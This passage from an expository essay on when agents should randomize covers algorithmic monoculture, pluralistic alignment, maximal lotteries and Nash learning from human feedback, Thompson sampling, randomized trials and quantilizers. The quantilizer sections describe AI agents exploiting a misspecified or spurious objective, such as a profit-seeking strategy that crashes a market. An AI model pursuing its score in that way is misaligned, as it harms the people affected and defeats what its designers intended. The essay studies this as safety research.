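Employers, too, can lose by sharing an algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, studied two firms that hire one person each, in random order. Each firm hires the top remaining candidate in either its own ranking or a shared algorithm's. The firms' own rankings are independent and equally accurate, and the algorithm's is more accurate. They proved that, under two mild conditions and for some levels of the algorithm's accuracy, each firm does better by using the algorithm whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither used it.

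In a small example that satisfies the theorem, three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0. Each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking half as likely when a firm produces it, and 0.46 times as likely when the algorithm does. The algorithm therefore puts the best candidate first 60 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for a firm's own ranking. The table gives the average value of a firm's hire.

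| This firm uses | Other firm uses its own ranking | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own ranking | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| The algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

The algorithm is better in both columns, so both firms adopt it and end up with 1.236 instead of 1.241. The loss comes from the second hire, because when both firms use the same list, the second to hire has to take the second name on it. If that firm has its own list, its first choice is often still available, and that person is better on average than a runner-up. For the same reason, a committee that has filled one post may do better to meet and rank the candidates again than to hire the runner-up from its first meeting.

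The loss in this example is tiny, and it disappears if the algorithm puts the best candidate first at least about 61 percent of the time. The theorem also supports independent judgment rather than randomizing. A committee that meets a second time may notice something it missed the first time, but a random number contains no information about the candidates.

### Doubts about the harm

Raghavan has since argued, with Hedden, that critics exaggerate the dangers of shared algorithms (*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, 2026). They point out that an employer cannot hire someone who has already taken another job. If three people apply for two jobs, one goes without, whether the firms use one ranking or two. The calculation for the ten employers works because one person can collect all ten interviews. Hedden and Raghavan think that an interview that doesn't lead to a job is often worth little,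 and that if the number of jobs is fixed, spreading out interviews changes who is unemployed but not how many.

They also doubt that different algorithms would spread jobs more evenly over time. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. The firms hire A and C. If both rankings reverse the next year, the firms hire C and A, and B is out of work again. If both firms had shared a single ranking, reversing it would have gotten the last-ranked candidate hired.

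They don't think Broome's theory settles the matter either, because they see no obvious reason to give a weaker claim any chance at all. They add that even if weaker claims should get some chance, and two candidates ought to have chances of 90 and 10 percent, giving the job to the stronger candidate is closer to that target than tossing a fair coin. This is a good objection to relying on a haphazard mix of algorithms, but a lottery weighted 90 to 10 would meet the target exactly.

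Pooling information can also work better than keeping it separate. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms hired the best people when they all used the average of every firm's estimates. They did slightly worse with separate estimates, and worse still when they shared a single estimate that was no better than any one firm's. But collecting every firm's judgment may be impractical. The objection Hedden and Raghavan find most compelling is that users of one system may all give up on an option after a few unlucky results and never learn that it is good.

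The case for independent lotteries is stronger for goods that one person can receive repeatedly. Hedden and Raghavan give the example of film awards, where every jury could choose the same actor.

Advice can also be too uniform when nobody is competing for a scarce good. Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, simulated 100 researchers who each made 20 yes-or-no choices about how to tackle a problem. An AI system could advise them on ten of them. When it told everyone to copy the most successful researcher, the advice helped only if those ten choices had little to do with the other ten and the researchers did not consult the system too often. The advice also reduced the variety of approaches by 25 percent on average.

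Fazelpour and colleagues then had the system advise copying a randomly chosen researcher from the top tenth. When the two halves of the problem were fully independent, this kept the benefits even with heavy use, and slightly outperformed advice tailored to each researcher. When the halves were closely connected, it did not help, because what worked for one researcher did not suit another's remaining choices, and choosing at random only changed which unsuitable advice each researcher received. Tailored advice helped in a much wider range of cases, but the simulated system always knew which single change would help a researcher most, which is unrealistic.

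## Randomizing to represent people who disagree

People who use the same AI system often want different things from it. Suppose 55 percent of a country's people think the voting age should be 18, 45 percent think it should be 16, and someone asks a language model which is right. The model could always side with the majority, give each answer in proportion to its support, or describe both views and leave the choice to the user.

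### Three forms of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways for a model to serve people who disagree. In Overton pluralism, the model presents all the reasonable views in one answer. In steerable pluralism, it answers from a perspective that someone has chosen, such as a religion or a school of philosophy. In distributional pluralism, it gives each answer as often as people in some population would. If 55 percent of them would answer "18" to a question and 45 percent would answer "16", the model would say "18" in 55 percent of conversations and "16" in the rest.

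Only distributional pluralism calls for a stochastic policy. A model can give the same balanced essay to everyone who asks about the voting age. A steerable model can also be deterministic, because a request for a socialist's view and a request for a conservative's view are different inputs. But a model that gives the same short answer every time cannot match the split in a divided population's opinions.

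A model can also report the split without randomizing, by saying that 55 percent of people favor 18. This is more useful than a single draw to someone who wants to know what the public thinks. Draws are useful when the model stands in for individual people, for example when researchers test a survey on simulated respondents. Sorensen and colleagues consider random draws undesirable where a model's behavior needs tight control, as in customer support.

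When people disagree, an agent can have a reason to randomize besides mirroring the population. The group may want a choice that it would not reject in favor of another, and sometimes no single option meets that standard.

### When majorities form a circle

Suppose an AI agent orders lunch every day for twelve coworkers, always from one of three restaurants, A, B and C. The coworkers rank the restaurants as follows.

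| Number of coworkers | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | C |
| 5 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |

Seven of the twelve coworkers prefer A to B, eight prefer B to C, and nine prefer C to A. So A beats B by 2 votes, B beats C by 4, and C beats A by 6. Each coworker has a consistent ranking, but the majorities form a cycle because different people make up each one.

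If the agent always orders from the same restaurant, it has to overrule a majority, whichever one it picks. Nine coworkers prefer C to A, seven prefer A to B, and eight prefer B to C. There is therefore no Condorcet winner, which is an option that beats each of the others in a head-to-head vote.

Cycles can occur in politics but are probably not widespread, according to a review of 37 empirical studies cited in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015). They become more likely as the number of options grows. In simulations with 15 voters and a common model of political preferences, a Condorcet winner existed 98 percent of the time with three options, but only 59 percent with fifty. A language model has far more than fifty possible answers to most questions, although many of them differ only in wording.

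### The maximal lottery

The agent could instead draw a restaurant at random, using probabilities that no alternative can beat on average. Each restaurant drawn from such a lottery would win or lose a vote against restaurant A by some margin, and the average margin over many draws measures how the lottery compares with A. A lottery is maximal if its average margin is never negative, whatever the alternative.

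Let a, b and c be the probabilities of the three restaurants. Against A, a draw of B loses by 2 votes, a draw of C wins by 6, and a draw of A ties. Working out the other two comparisons in the same way gives three conditions:

- Against A: 6c − 2b ≥ 0
- Against B: 2a − 4c ≥ 0
- Against C: 4b − 6a ≥ 0

Together they require c ≥ b/3 ≥ a/2 ≥ c, which is possible only if c, b/3 and a/2 are equal. So a = 2c and b = 3c, and the lottery must give A a probability of 1/3, B 1/2 and C 1/6.

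With these numbers, the average margin is 1 − 1 = 0 against A, 2/3 − 2/3 = 0 against B, and 2 − 2 = 0 against C. No restaurant beats the lottery, and no other lottery does either, because its margin would be an average of these three zeros. In a game where two caterers compete for the coworkers' votes, these probabilities are a minimax strategy, like Ann's fair coin in matching pennies.

The lottery does not please a majority every day. When the agent draws A, nine coworkers would still rather have C. But no single restaurant would do better on average than the lottery.

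The lottery also doesn't match the coworkers' first choices. A third of them like C best, but the lottery picks it only one day in six. If C closed, A would beat B by seven votes to five, and the maximal lottery would choose A every day, because it always gives a Condorcet winner a probability of 1.

A simpler rule, random dictatorship, draws one person and follows their first choice. It would give A a 25 percent chance, B 42 percent and C 33 percent. Nobody gains by lying about their favorite, because their answer matters only if the draw picks them. Brandl and colleagues note that this rule randomizes over all the options in almost every election. Maximal lotteries randomize only when there is no Condorcet winner, and in simulations with up to 30 options, they randomized over fewer than four options on average.

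The main argument for maximal lotteries is a theorem about two kinds of consistency. The first requires that if two groups would each accept the same lottery, the combined group accepts it too. The second concerns variants of the same option, such as two branches of restaurant B that everyone ranks next to each other. Adding a branch should not change the probabilities of A and C, and the two branches should split B's probability as they would in a vote between them alone.

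Brandl and colleagues proved that no rule that only names winners, without giving them probabilities, can meet both requirements, and that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic rule that can. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) extended the proof to the usual setting with a finite number of voters. The theorem assumes a few technical conditions and an unlimited supply of possible options. If the supply is limited, other rules can also meet both requirements.

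### A game between two policies

Developers train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers, much like the coworkers' votes. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns to give every answer y a score r(y). It usually assumes that a person prefers y to another answer y′ with probability

P(y ≻ y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(y′) − r(y))).

The developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. Scores cannot represent a cycle, because if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, A also scores higher than C.

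Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a reward model trained on unlimited data, with no restrictions on its scores, ranks answers by how often people prefer them to a randomly chosen alternative. This is the Borda count, another eighteenth-century voting rule. Among the coworkers, B and C each win 13 individual comparisons, and A wins 10. A tiny imbalance in the data would therefore decide whether a model that maximized its reward always chose B or always chose C.

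Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed doing without the scores. They train a preference model that looks at two answers together and estimates the probability that a random person prefers the first. Two policies, π and π′, then play a game in which each draws an answer to the same prompt and tries to produce the one that people prefer. The aim is to find the policy that does best against its toughest opponent:

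max_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′).

For a single prompt with a finite number of answers, the solution is a maximal lottery. Beating an option by 2 votes among twelve people is the same as winning 7/12 of comparisons, so the two games differ only in scoring. A policy that draws A, B and C with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 wins half the time against any opponent, counting a tie as half a win. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) proved in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that the solution and the maximal lottery are the same if people who are indifferent between two answers are equally likely to pick either.

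During training, the model and an opponent that blends the model with its starting version each produce an answer. The preference model compares the two answers, and training makes winning answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model near its starting version by growing with the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With this penalty, the solution is no longer exactly the maximal lottery.

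Munos and colleagues compare the two methods in an example with three answers and three types of people. Type 1 prefers answer 2 to answer 1, type 2 prefers answer 1 to answer 3, and type 3 prefers answer 3 to answer 2. Each type is indifferent about the other pairs. If the types make up 32, 34 and 34 percent of the population, a model that maximizes the learned reward always gives answer 1. If the shares change to 36, 32 and 32 percent, it always gives answer 2. The Nash policy changes only slightly, from giving the three answers 34, 34 and 32 percent of the time to giving them 32, 32 and 36 percent of the time.

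Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested both methods by training small language models on invented preferences about colors. When the preferences formed an evenly balanced cycle, the model trained on rewards always named the same color, while the one trained through the game named each color about a third of the time.

In another test, two-fifths of the population ranked red first, green second and blue third, and the rest ranked blue first, red second and green third. Blue was most people's favorite, but red won the Borda count, and the reward-trained model nearly always chose red. When green was removed, it chose blue, although nobody's preference between red and blue had changed. The game-trained model chose blue both times. These results confirm the theory for three one-word answers but provide little evidence about how often real preferences form cycles.

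Munos and colleagues also tried their method on summarizing text. One version won about 60 percent of its comparisons with a reward-trained model. But another language model judged them, and the researchers caution that the two approaches are hard to compare fairly.

Reward-trained models usually keep some randomness, because developers apply a similar penalty to them. In theory, the best policy under the penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

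π₀(y) × exp(βr(y)),

where π₀ is the starting model and β controls how strongly the training favors high scores. The resulting mixture therefore depends partly on what the starting model tended to say, which may have little to do with what people want.

Halpern and colleagues also give a welfare argument. A comparison shows which answer someone prefers but not how much they care, so any method can choose an answer that people like less than another it could have chosen. To measure this loss, suppose each person's liking for an answer lies between 0 and 1. When someone's liking for two answers differs by d, they pick the one they like more with probability 1/(1 + exp(−ηd)), so people choose more reliably when η is larger. A policy's distortion is the highest average liking that any policy could achieve, divided by the average liking this policy achieves, in the worst case that fits the data.

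For large η, a maximal lottery's distortion is at most about η/2, and no method that collects one comparison per person can guarantee less. Always giving the answer with the highest learned reward can lead to a distortion of about η or more. This is a reason to use maximal lotteries, but not always a reason to randomize, because a maximal lottery always picks the Condorcet winner when there is one.

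### Matching each group's share

If 51 percent of people prefer answer A and 49 percent prefer B, both reward maximization and Nash learning always give A, unless a penalty prevents it. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, object that this misrepresents the population and that a small shift in opinion would reverse every answer. They want each answer's probability to be at least some positive fraction of the share of people who rank it first. No rule can ensure this and also always choose a Condorcet winner, because in the 51–49 example A would need all of the probability and B would need some.

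Pairwise comparisons are sometimes not enough to work out what share of people favors each answer. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers in the order A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair is tied, and nobody's favorite is B. If half instead rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, every pair is still tied, but B is the favorite of half the people.

Kim and colleagues therefore work with upper limits. Let uᵢ be the share of people who side with answer i in its worst comparison. No more than that share can have it as their favorite, because anyone who did would also side with it in that comparison. Their rule gives answer i the probability

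uᵢ / Σⱼ uⱼ.

For the coworkers, the limits are 3/12 for A, 5/12 for B and 4/12 for C. These add up to 1, so they must be the exact shares of first choices. The rule therefore gives the same probabilities as random dictatorship, without anyone stating a favorite. When every pair is tied, each limit is 1/2 and the rule gives each answer a probability of 1/3. If half the people rank one answer first, that answer gets two-thirds of its share. Kim and colleagues prove that with three answers, no method based only on comparisons can guarantee every answer more than two-thirds of its share.

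In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies, the rule gave even the worst-represented movie an average of 49 percent of its proportional share, while reward maximization and Nash learning gave some movies no chance. But people preferred the rule's choice to a randomly picked movie only 60 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for reward maximization and 77 percent for Nash learning. An adjustable version of the rule can trade some proportionality for more popular choices.

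The experiment also measured how much a group could gain by misreporting its preferences. On average, misreporting raised the probability of the group's favorite by 6.1 percentage points under reward maximization and 1.2 points under Nash learning, but by less than 0.1 points under one setting of the adjustable rule.

Proportionality was harder to achieve in a language model. When Kim and colleagues trained one on preferences among ten colors, the worst-represented color got less than 9 percent of its proportional share.

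### Letting the user choose

A model can also offer several answers and let each user pick one. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, prove that for any number k, some policy has the following property. If the model draws k answers from it independently, a random user will like at least one of them as much as any rival model's single answer with probability at least

k / (k + 1).

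This is 75 percent for three answers and 90 percent for nine, and no method can guarantee more in general.

The proof uses a game with k + 1 players. Each draws one answer from its policy and tries to produce the one that a random user likes best. If they all use the same policy, each player beats all the others with probability at most 1/(k + 1), since the players are interchangeable. If this policy is an equilibrium, a player who switches to a different policy cannot beat the other k more often than that. So with probability at least k/(k + 1), the user likes the best of the other k answers at least as much as that player's answer.

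Even if a model draws several answers from a Nash policy, some users may never see their favorite. In the 51–49 case, the policy gives A every time, so 49 percent of users never see theirs. If the model instead flipped a fair coin for each of two answers, every user would have a 75 percent chance of seeing their favorite at least once.

If A and B are the only possible answers, the model should show both. Random draws are useful when there are too many answers to list. The theorem also assumes that users recognize what they like best, and that each has either a ranking or a choice rule that makes better-liked answers more likely to be chosen. A policy designed for a long list can do badly when the user sees only one answer. If it was designed for nine answers, Cai and Zheng's guarantee falls from 90 to 10 percent.

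### Objections to drawing opinions by lot

A model that randomizes its answers to represent people who disagree might tell one user that the voting age should be 16 and the next that it should be 18. Together, the answers may reflect the population, but each user sees only one and may mistake it for the model's considered view. The model could explain that it picked one of several common opinions at random, but describing them all might be better.

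This matters less when the same people see many draws. Brandl and colleagues acknowledge that many people would consider a lottery for the US presidency a failure of democracy. They think lotteries are more acceptable for frequent, minor decisions, such as where a group of coworkers has lunch. They also note that the probabilities can be used as shares of time or money instead, without any lottery. For example, in every six days the agent could order from A twice, B three times and C once.

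Separate draws can also make a model contradict itself, for example by recommending lower taxes in one reply and higher public spending in the next. Halpern and colleagues describe a method for training several reward models, each with coherent preferences, that together reproduce the population's choices. A system could draw one of these models and use it for a whole conversation.

A model should not choose its answers to factual questions at random. If a fifth of the population believes that antibiotics cure colds, a model that matched the population would say they do in one conversation out of five. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish correct answers, which evidence can settle or nearly everyone accepts, from reasonable ones, which have some evidence or substantial support. Randomizing only on questions without a correct answer mostly solves the problem, but popular mistakes also have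 substantial support, so evidence has to take priority over popularity. When the evidence is inconclusive, the model can state how likely each answer is instead of picking one at random.

Some views are also harmful. If 2 percent of people would tell a friend that it is fine to drive home drunk, a model that matched the population would give this advice about 20,000 times in a million conversations where the question came up. Sorensen and colleagues suggest drawing only from views within a window of reasonableness, but someone must decide what is reasonable. A maximal lottery excludes a harmful view if some alternative beats every other answer, but not if the harmful view is the majority's favorite. Developers must also decide which population to match, and there is no obvious choice for a model that people use worldwide.

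For many questions, one balanced answer is better than any randomly drawn one. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports the view that ordinary training is compatible with balanced answers, because long replies typically include a few perspectives. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to train even a single small model to give them, and cites a 2024 argument that developers should aim for this instead of matching the distribution of people's views. But balanced answers can mislead by making a fringe view look as well supported as a mainstream one. They also take up space, and an agent that has to order lunch, name a character or give a one-word reply can't fairly represent all the options.

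In those cases, the alternative to a draw is often a fixed default, and its effects add up when millions of people use the same model. Suppose ten million undecided people ask a question on which the public is split 52 to 48, and one in twenty adopts the model's answer. If the model always gives the majority's view, 500,000 people move in the same direction. If it draws its answers in proportion to public opinion, about 260,000 move one way and 240,000 the other, for a net shift of 20,000. The one-in-twenty figure is invented, but Sorensen and colleagues cite research in which opinionated advice from language models influenced users' judgments.

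Halpern and colleagues add that trained models tend to reuse a few high-scoring answers. Drawing from a mixture of policies counteracts this, which they think could be especially valuable in creative work. Tailoring answers to each user would also avoid a single default, but it could reinforce what people already believe. On a political question, the model could prevent the shift just as well by presenting both sides or declining to take a side. The argument from scale therefore supports a lottery mainly when the model has to settle on one answer and neither the evidence nor the user's wishes favor a particular one.

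## Randomizing because the agent may be wrong

An agent that is unsure of a fact might treat its own doubts like a divided population and give each answer as often as it expects that answer to be true. This is almost always a mistake. Take the deck in which 70 percent of the cards are blue, and suppose someone reshuffles it before every draw. A player who guesses blue with probability g is right with probability

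0.7g + 0.3(1 − g) = 0.3 + 0.4g.

As before, this gives 70 percent for always guessing blue and 58 percent for guessing blue only 70 percent of the time.

People often guess each outcome in proportion to how often it occurs, which psychologists call "probability matching". Saldana, Claidière and colleagues (2022), in *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*, paid adults to choose between two shapes 240 times. One shape won 70 percent of the time. People picked it about 70 percent of the time in the first 60 choices and only gradually picked it more often. They improved faster with three shapes. Guinea baboons playing for food settled on the best shape in both versions.

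One explanation is that people are looking for a pattern, which is harder with three shapes. *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching* points to people's tendencies to try out options and to give recent results too much weight. But a player looking for a pattern still has no reason to bet on red, because she sees every card whatever she bets and can test a theory by guessing silently while betting on blue.

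The same applies to a language model that is 70 percent sure a bridge opened in 1932. It should give that date and say how sure it is. If it drew its answer at random instead, three users in ten would get a date it considers less likely, and none of the users would learn that the date was in doubt.

### When the frequencies are the goal

Calibrated sampling means producing outputs at the frequencies given by a target distribution. It is the right approach when the task is to match those frequencies, as in simulating survey respondents or generating scenarios. For example, if a city floods in 5 percent of years, a planner who asks for 200 imaginary years needs about ten with floods. If the model wrote the most typical year every time, the planner could not use the scenarios to test the city's flood defenses.

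*Failure to Mix* (Yang and Zhang, 2025) gives an example from genetics. A laboratory measures how active genes are by reading short pieces of genetic material and counting how many come from each gene. So far, 1,000 pieces have matched gene A and 1,500 have matched gene B. A new piece fits both equally well. A model should assign such pieces to A with 40 percent probability so that the totals reflect the genes' real activity. All five models that Yang and Zhang tested calculated this probability but failed to act on it.

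If there are 500 ambiguous pieces and the model assigns all of them to B, A's share of the total falls from 40 to 33 percent. But with the same evidence, always choosing B would be best if the laboratory only wanted to place as many pieces correctly as possible. It would be right 60 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for choosing at random in proportion to the probabilities.

Yang and Zhang make a similar argument about choosing research ideas. A laboratory may want to spend most of its effort on safe projects and some on long shots, but that target doesn't make any single choice of project right or wrong. If an AI scientist always picks the kind of project with the highest target share, it will never work on a long shot. A planner who sees the whole list could meet the target exactly with a quota, just as a program that sees all 500 ambiguous pieces could assign 200 to A and 300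 to B. Random draws are useful when separate runs of a model each choose without seeing the others' choices.

### Exploring with Thompson sampling

The card player learns the same thing whatever she bets, but the doctor choosing between two migraine drugs finds out how well a drug works only by prescribing it. If she doesn't know the drugs' success rates, she has a reason to try the one that currently looks worse.

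Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, is a simple way to do this. The doctor describes her beliefs about each drug's success rate with a beta distribution, a curve over the possible rates from 0 to 1. Beta(a, b) has a mean of a/(a + b) and narrows as a and b grow. As *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (2011) describes, she starts with Beta(1, 1), which treats every rate as equally likely. She then adds 1 to a after each success and 1 to b after each failure.

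Suppose drug A has worked for six patients out of ten, and drug B for one out of two. Her beliefs are then Beta(7, 5) for A, with a mean of 58 percent, and Beta(2, 2) for B, with a mean of 50 percent. For the next patient she does the following:

1. She draws one possible success rate from each curve, for example 0.55 for A and 0.71 for B.
2. She prescribes the drug with the higher draw, in this case B.
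3. She sees whether it works and updates the curve for B.

Before the draw, B had a 38 percent chance of being chosen, which is the probability that B is the better drug given what she knows. If B works for this patient, its chance of being chosen next time rises to 54 percent, and if it fails, the chance falls to 23 percent. As results accumulate, the curves narrow and she almost always prescribes the better drug.

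*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) warns against a common misreading, in which the doctor draws an imaginary *outcome* for each drug instead of a success rate. Suppose she has treated enough patients to know that the rates are 80 and 60 percent. If she drew a success or failure for each drug at those rates, chose the one that succeeded and broke ties with a coin, she would still prescribe the worse drug 40 percent of the time. She would be probability matching again, since she has nothing left to learn.

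The usual measure of an exploration method is its regret, the total reward it loses compared with choosing the best option every time. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives a bound for Thompson sampling, whose expected regret over T choices among K options grows no faster than √(KT ln T). Going from 1,000 patients to 100,000 multiplies the number of patients by 100 but the bound by only about 13, so the average loss per patient shrinks towards zero as the number of patients grows.

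As the averaging argument implies, a deterministic plan can do at least as well as a randomized one. Suppose drug A is known to work for 60 percent of patients, and the doctor has no idea how well drug B works, so she starts from a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1). She could prescribe B until it first fails, then switch to A for good. With three patients, she would cure 1.78 on average, slightly fewer than the 1.80 she would cure by always prescribing A. With four, she would cure 2.43 compared with 2.40, and no other plan does better. She can decide whether to try B based on how many patients are still to come, without randomizing.

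The best plan is hard to find in larger problems. *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017) notes that a method called dynamic programming solves the problem exactly but is intractable in most cases. The statistician John Gittins found an exception in 1979 for problems that never end and in which later rewards count for less. The agent calculates a number for each option, now called its Gittins index, and takes the option with the highest index. *The Gittins Index* (2025) explains that this deterministic rule is optimal in a broad class of problems and often performs well even where it is not optimal.

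Thompson sampling therefore mainly saves computation. It is also convenient when many agents act before any of them sees results. If a hundred clinics pool their data once a month and follow a deterministic rule that depends only on that data, they will all prescribe the same drug until the next update. If each clinic instead uses Thompson sampling with the numbers above, about 38 will try B on their first patient.

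Exploration also puts particular people at risk. A patient who gets the drug that looks worse may be helping later patients while getting worse treatment herself, so an aligned agent should explore only within limits that the people who bear the risk would accept.

### Randomized trials

Medical researchers usually assign patients to a new treatment or an old one at random, so that nothing about the patients determines which treatment they get. Everyone agrees that researchers should balance the traits they know to matter, for instance by splitting smokers evenly between the groups. The dispute over randomizing concerns traits that nobody has thought of. The statistician R. A. Fisher, whom Icard quotes, wrote that the uncontrolled causes that may influence a result are "always strictly innumerable", so no researcher can deliberately balance them all.

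Bayesians reply that drawing lots doesn't reliably balance them either, except in large trials. If five patients out of ten have some unknown trait and a researcher randomly picks five for treatment, there is a 21 percent chance that one group gets at least four of the five. If 500 of 1,000 patients have the trait, the share of the treatment group with it will almost always be within a few percentage points of half. A researcher who has no idea who has the trait has no reason to expect a random assignment to be better balanced than one she picks herself.

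Icard draws on Kadane and Seidenfeld's distinction between experiments to learn and experiments to prove. The Bayesian reply works for a researcher who only wants to learn something herself, but not for one who has to convince a government agency. The agency may suspect her of favoring one group, as Bob suspected Ann earlier, unless a lottery chose the groups. Some readers may also reject every trial that isn't randomized, which gives her a reason to randomize even if she disagrees with their rule.

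A researcher may also worry that she will unknowingly steer healthier patients towards her favorite treatment. Assigning treatments by lottery protects her from that error. An AI agent that compares two versions of a product for a company is in a similar position, since the people who rely on its results may not trust its judgment. Randomizing would give them reason to trust the results, and they would have even more reason if someone else supplied the random numbers.

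### A coin against the worst case

An agent may also be unable to settle on a single probability. Zollman describes a traveler who can book a trip with a short layover or a long one. The short one is better unless her first flight is late, in which case she misses her connection. Flights on this route are late 20 percent of the time, but up to 70 percent of the time in bad weather like that forecast for her day. She can't say where in that range the true chance lies.

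Suppose the short trip is worth 1 if she makes her connection and 0 if she misses it. Zollman leaves the values of the long trip open. Suppose the long trip is worth 0.8 if she would have missed her connection on the short one, but only 0.3 if she would have made it, because she will blame herself for the wasted hours. The table shows the expected utility of each choice at both ends of the range.

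| Choice | 20% chance of delay | 70% chance of delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short layover | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Long layover | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Fair coin | 0.60 | 0.475 | 0.475 |

Under a rule called Γ-maximin (gamma-maximin), she should choose the option with the best worst case, which is to flip the coin. A biased coin that picks the short layover one time in three is better still, and is worth 0.533 whatever the chance of delay. Randomizing helps because the two trips do badly in different circumstances, so mixing them evens out the result.

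This is the strict preference for randomizing that Bayesians rule out, and it leads to regret after the draw. If the coin lands on the short layover, her worst case drops from 0.475 to 0.30, and she wishes she had booked the long one. According to Zollman, several philosophers who accept imprecise probabilities reject Γ-maximin for broadly this reason. A Bayesian would tell her to settle on a single probability. At 47 percent, both trips and any coin, however weighted, would be worth about 0.533 to her, and at any other probability one of the trips would be worth more than the coin.

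Zollman applies the same reasoning to a traveler who is unsure of his values. Leaving early is better for his career and leaving late is better for his family, and he can't decide how much weight to give each. If only one of them matters, either departure time could turn out to be worth 0, while flipping a fair coin has an expected value of 0.5 on any weighting. An agent that books travel for someone else and is unsure what they care about can usually do better by asking them than by flipping a coin.

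### Quantilizers

Flipping a coin protects the traveler against a wrong probability. An agent can also have the wrong goal, because its utility function leaves out something people care about. An agent told to make money on the stock market may find a profitable strategy that also crashes the market. Searching harder for the highest-scoring action makes such gaps more dangerous, because that action may exploit them.

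In *Quantilizers* (2016), Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed an agent that chooses at random among good actions instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the idea. The designers pick a base distribution γ that they trust, such as the probability that a human would take each action. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the base distribution's probability, and samples from those actions in proportion to their base probabilities. It imitates the base distribution when q is 1 and becomes a maximizer as q approaches 0.

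A small example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows why randomizing can help. A language model has three possible answers to a prompt, and the score it is supposed to maximize is partly spurious.

| Answer | Base probability | Score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.62 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.64 | 0.4 |

A maximizer always gives answer 3, the worst of the three. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 keeps the highest-scoring tenth of the base distribution, which consists of the 2 percent for answer 3 and 8 of the 49 percentage points for answer 1. It therefore gives answer 3 a fifth of the time and answer 1 otherwise, for an average quality of 0.80, compared with 0.74 for the base model. With q = 0.5, the average rises to 0.88.

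The guarantee takes only a few lines to prove. Let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer takes action a. If a is in the top fraction, the agent divides its base probability by q so that the probabilities add up to 1 again. If a is on the boundary, the agent keeps only part of it, and if a is below the boundary, Q(a) is 0. So for every action,

Q(a) ≤ γ(a) / q.

Now let H be any set of harmful actions. Adding up the inequality over all the actions in H gives

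Q(H) ≤ γ(H) / q.

A quantilizer makes any harm at most 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. If a human would cause some disaster one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes it at most one time in 100,000. When harms vary in severity, the expected damage from any kind of harm also rises by at most a factor of 1/q. These limits hold even if the designers don't know which actions are harmful or why.

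This guarantee requires randomizing. A deterministic agent gives one action a probability of 1, which stays within the limit only if that action's base probability is at least q. When an agent chooses among millions of detailed plans, no plan has a base probability that high. Taylor also proved that no other policy within the limit has a higher expected utility. The limit caps each action's probability at γ(a)/q, so the agent does best by giving the top-ranked actions as much probability as the cap allows, in order, until the total reaches 1.

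If an agent can estimate the hidden harms well, it should do as a Bayesian would suggest: subtract them from the value of each action and take the action that scores best. The averaging argument then applies as usual. Quantilizing is for designers who don't trust the estimates. It guards against the worst possible arrangement of hidden harms, much as the traveler's coin guards against the worst chance of delay.

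The same mathematics helps to choose q. Suppose the actions' utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the base distribution, and the average hidden cost of a base action is k. The quantilizer's utility averages 1 − q/2, and its hidden cost is at most k/q, so its true value is at least

1 − q/2 − k/q.

The guarantee is highest when q = √(2k). If k is 0.01, the best q is about 0.14, which guarantees 0.86, compared with 0.49 for imitating the base. At q = 0.01 the guarantee vanishes, because the hidden cost could be as large as 1.

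### Objections to quantilizers

*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. The source matters because the guarantee only limits harm to 1/q times the base distribution's rate. If people doing a job make a serious error once in a hundred attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 will make it once in ten if those errors all score in the top tenth.

MIRI acknowledges another difficulty when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad effects. Some everyday human decisions may do great harm that others offset by doing great good. A quantilizer might keep most of the harm and lose the good, because its utility function measures neither. The LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* shows that only exact imitation has a guarantee when the unmeasured effects can be unlimited in both directions. If the possible losses have a known limit, the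 agent may do better to maximize.

Repeated use also weakens the guarantee. Suppose a disaster requires two unusual actions in a row, each of which the base takes one time in 1,000. The base then causes the disaster one time in a million. An agent that quantilizes each step separately with q = 0.1 can take each action one time in 100, and so cause the disaster one time in 10,000, or 100 times as often as the base. With twenty steps, it could in principle be 10²⁰ times as often. If each step's harm were independent of the others, the expected total would still rise only tenfold, but designers can't always know that the harms are independent.

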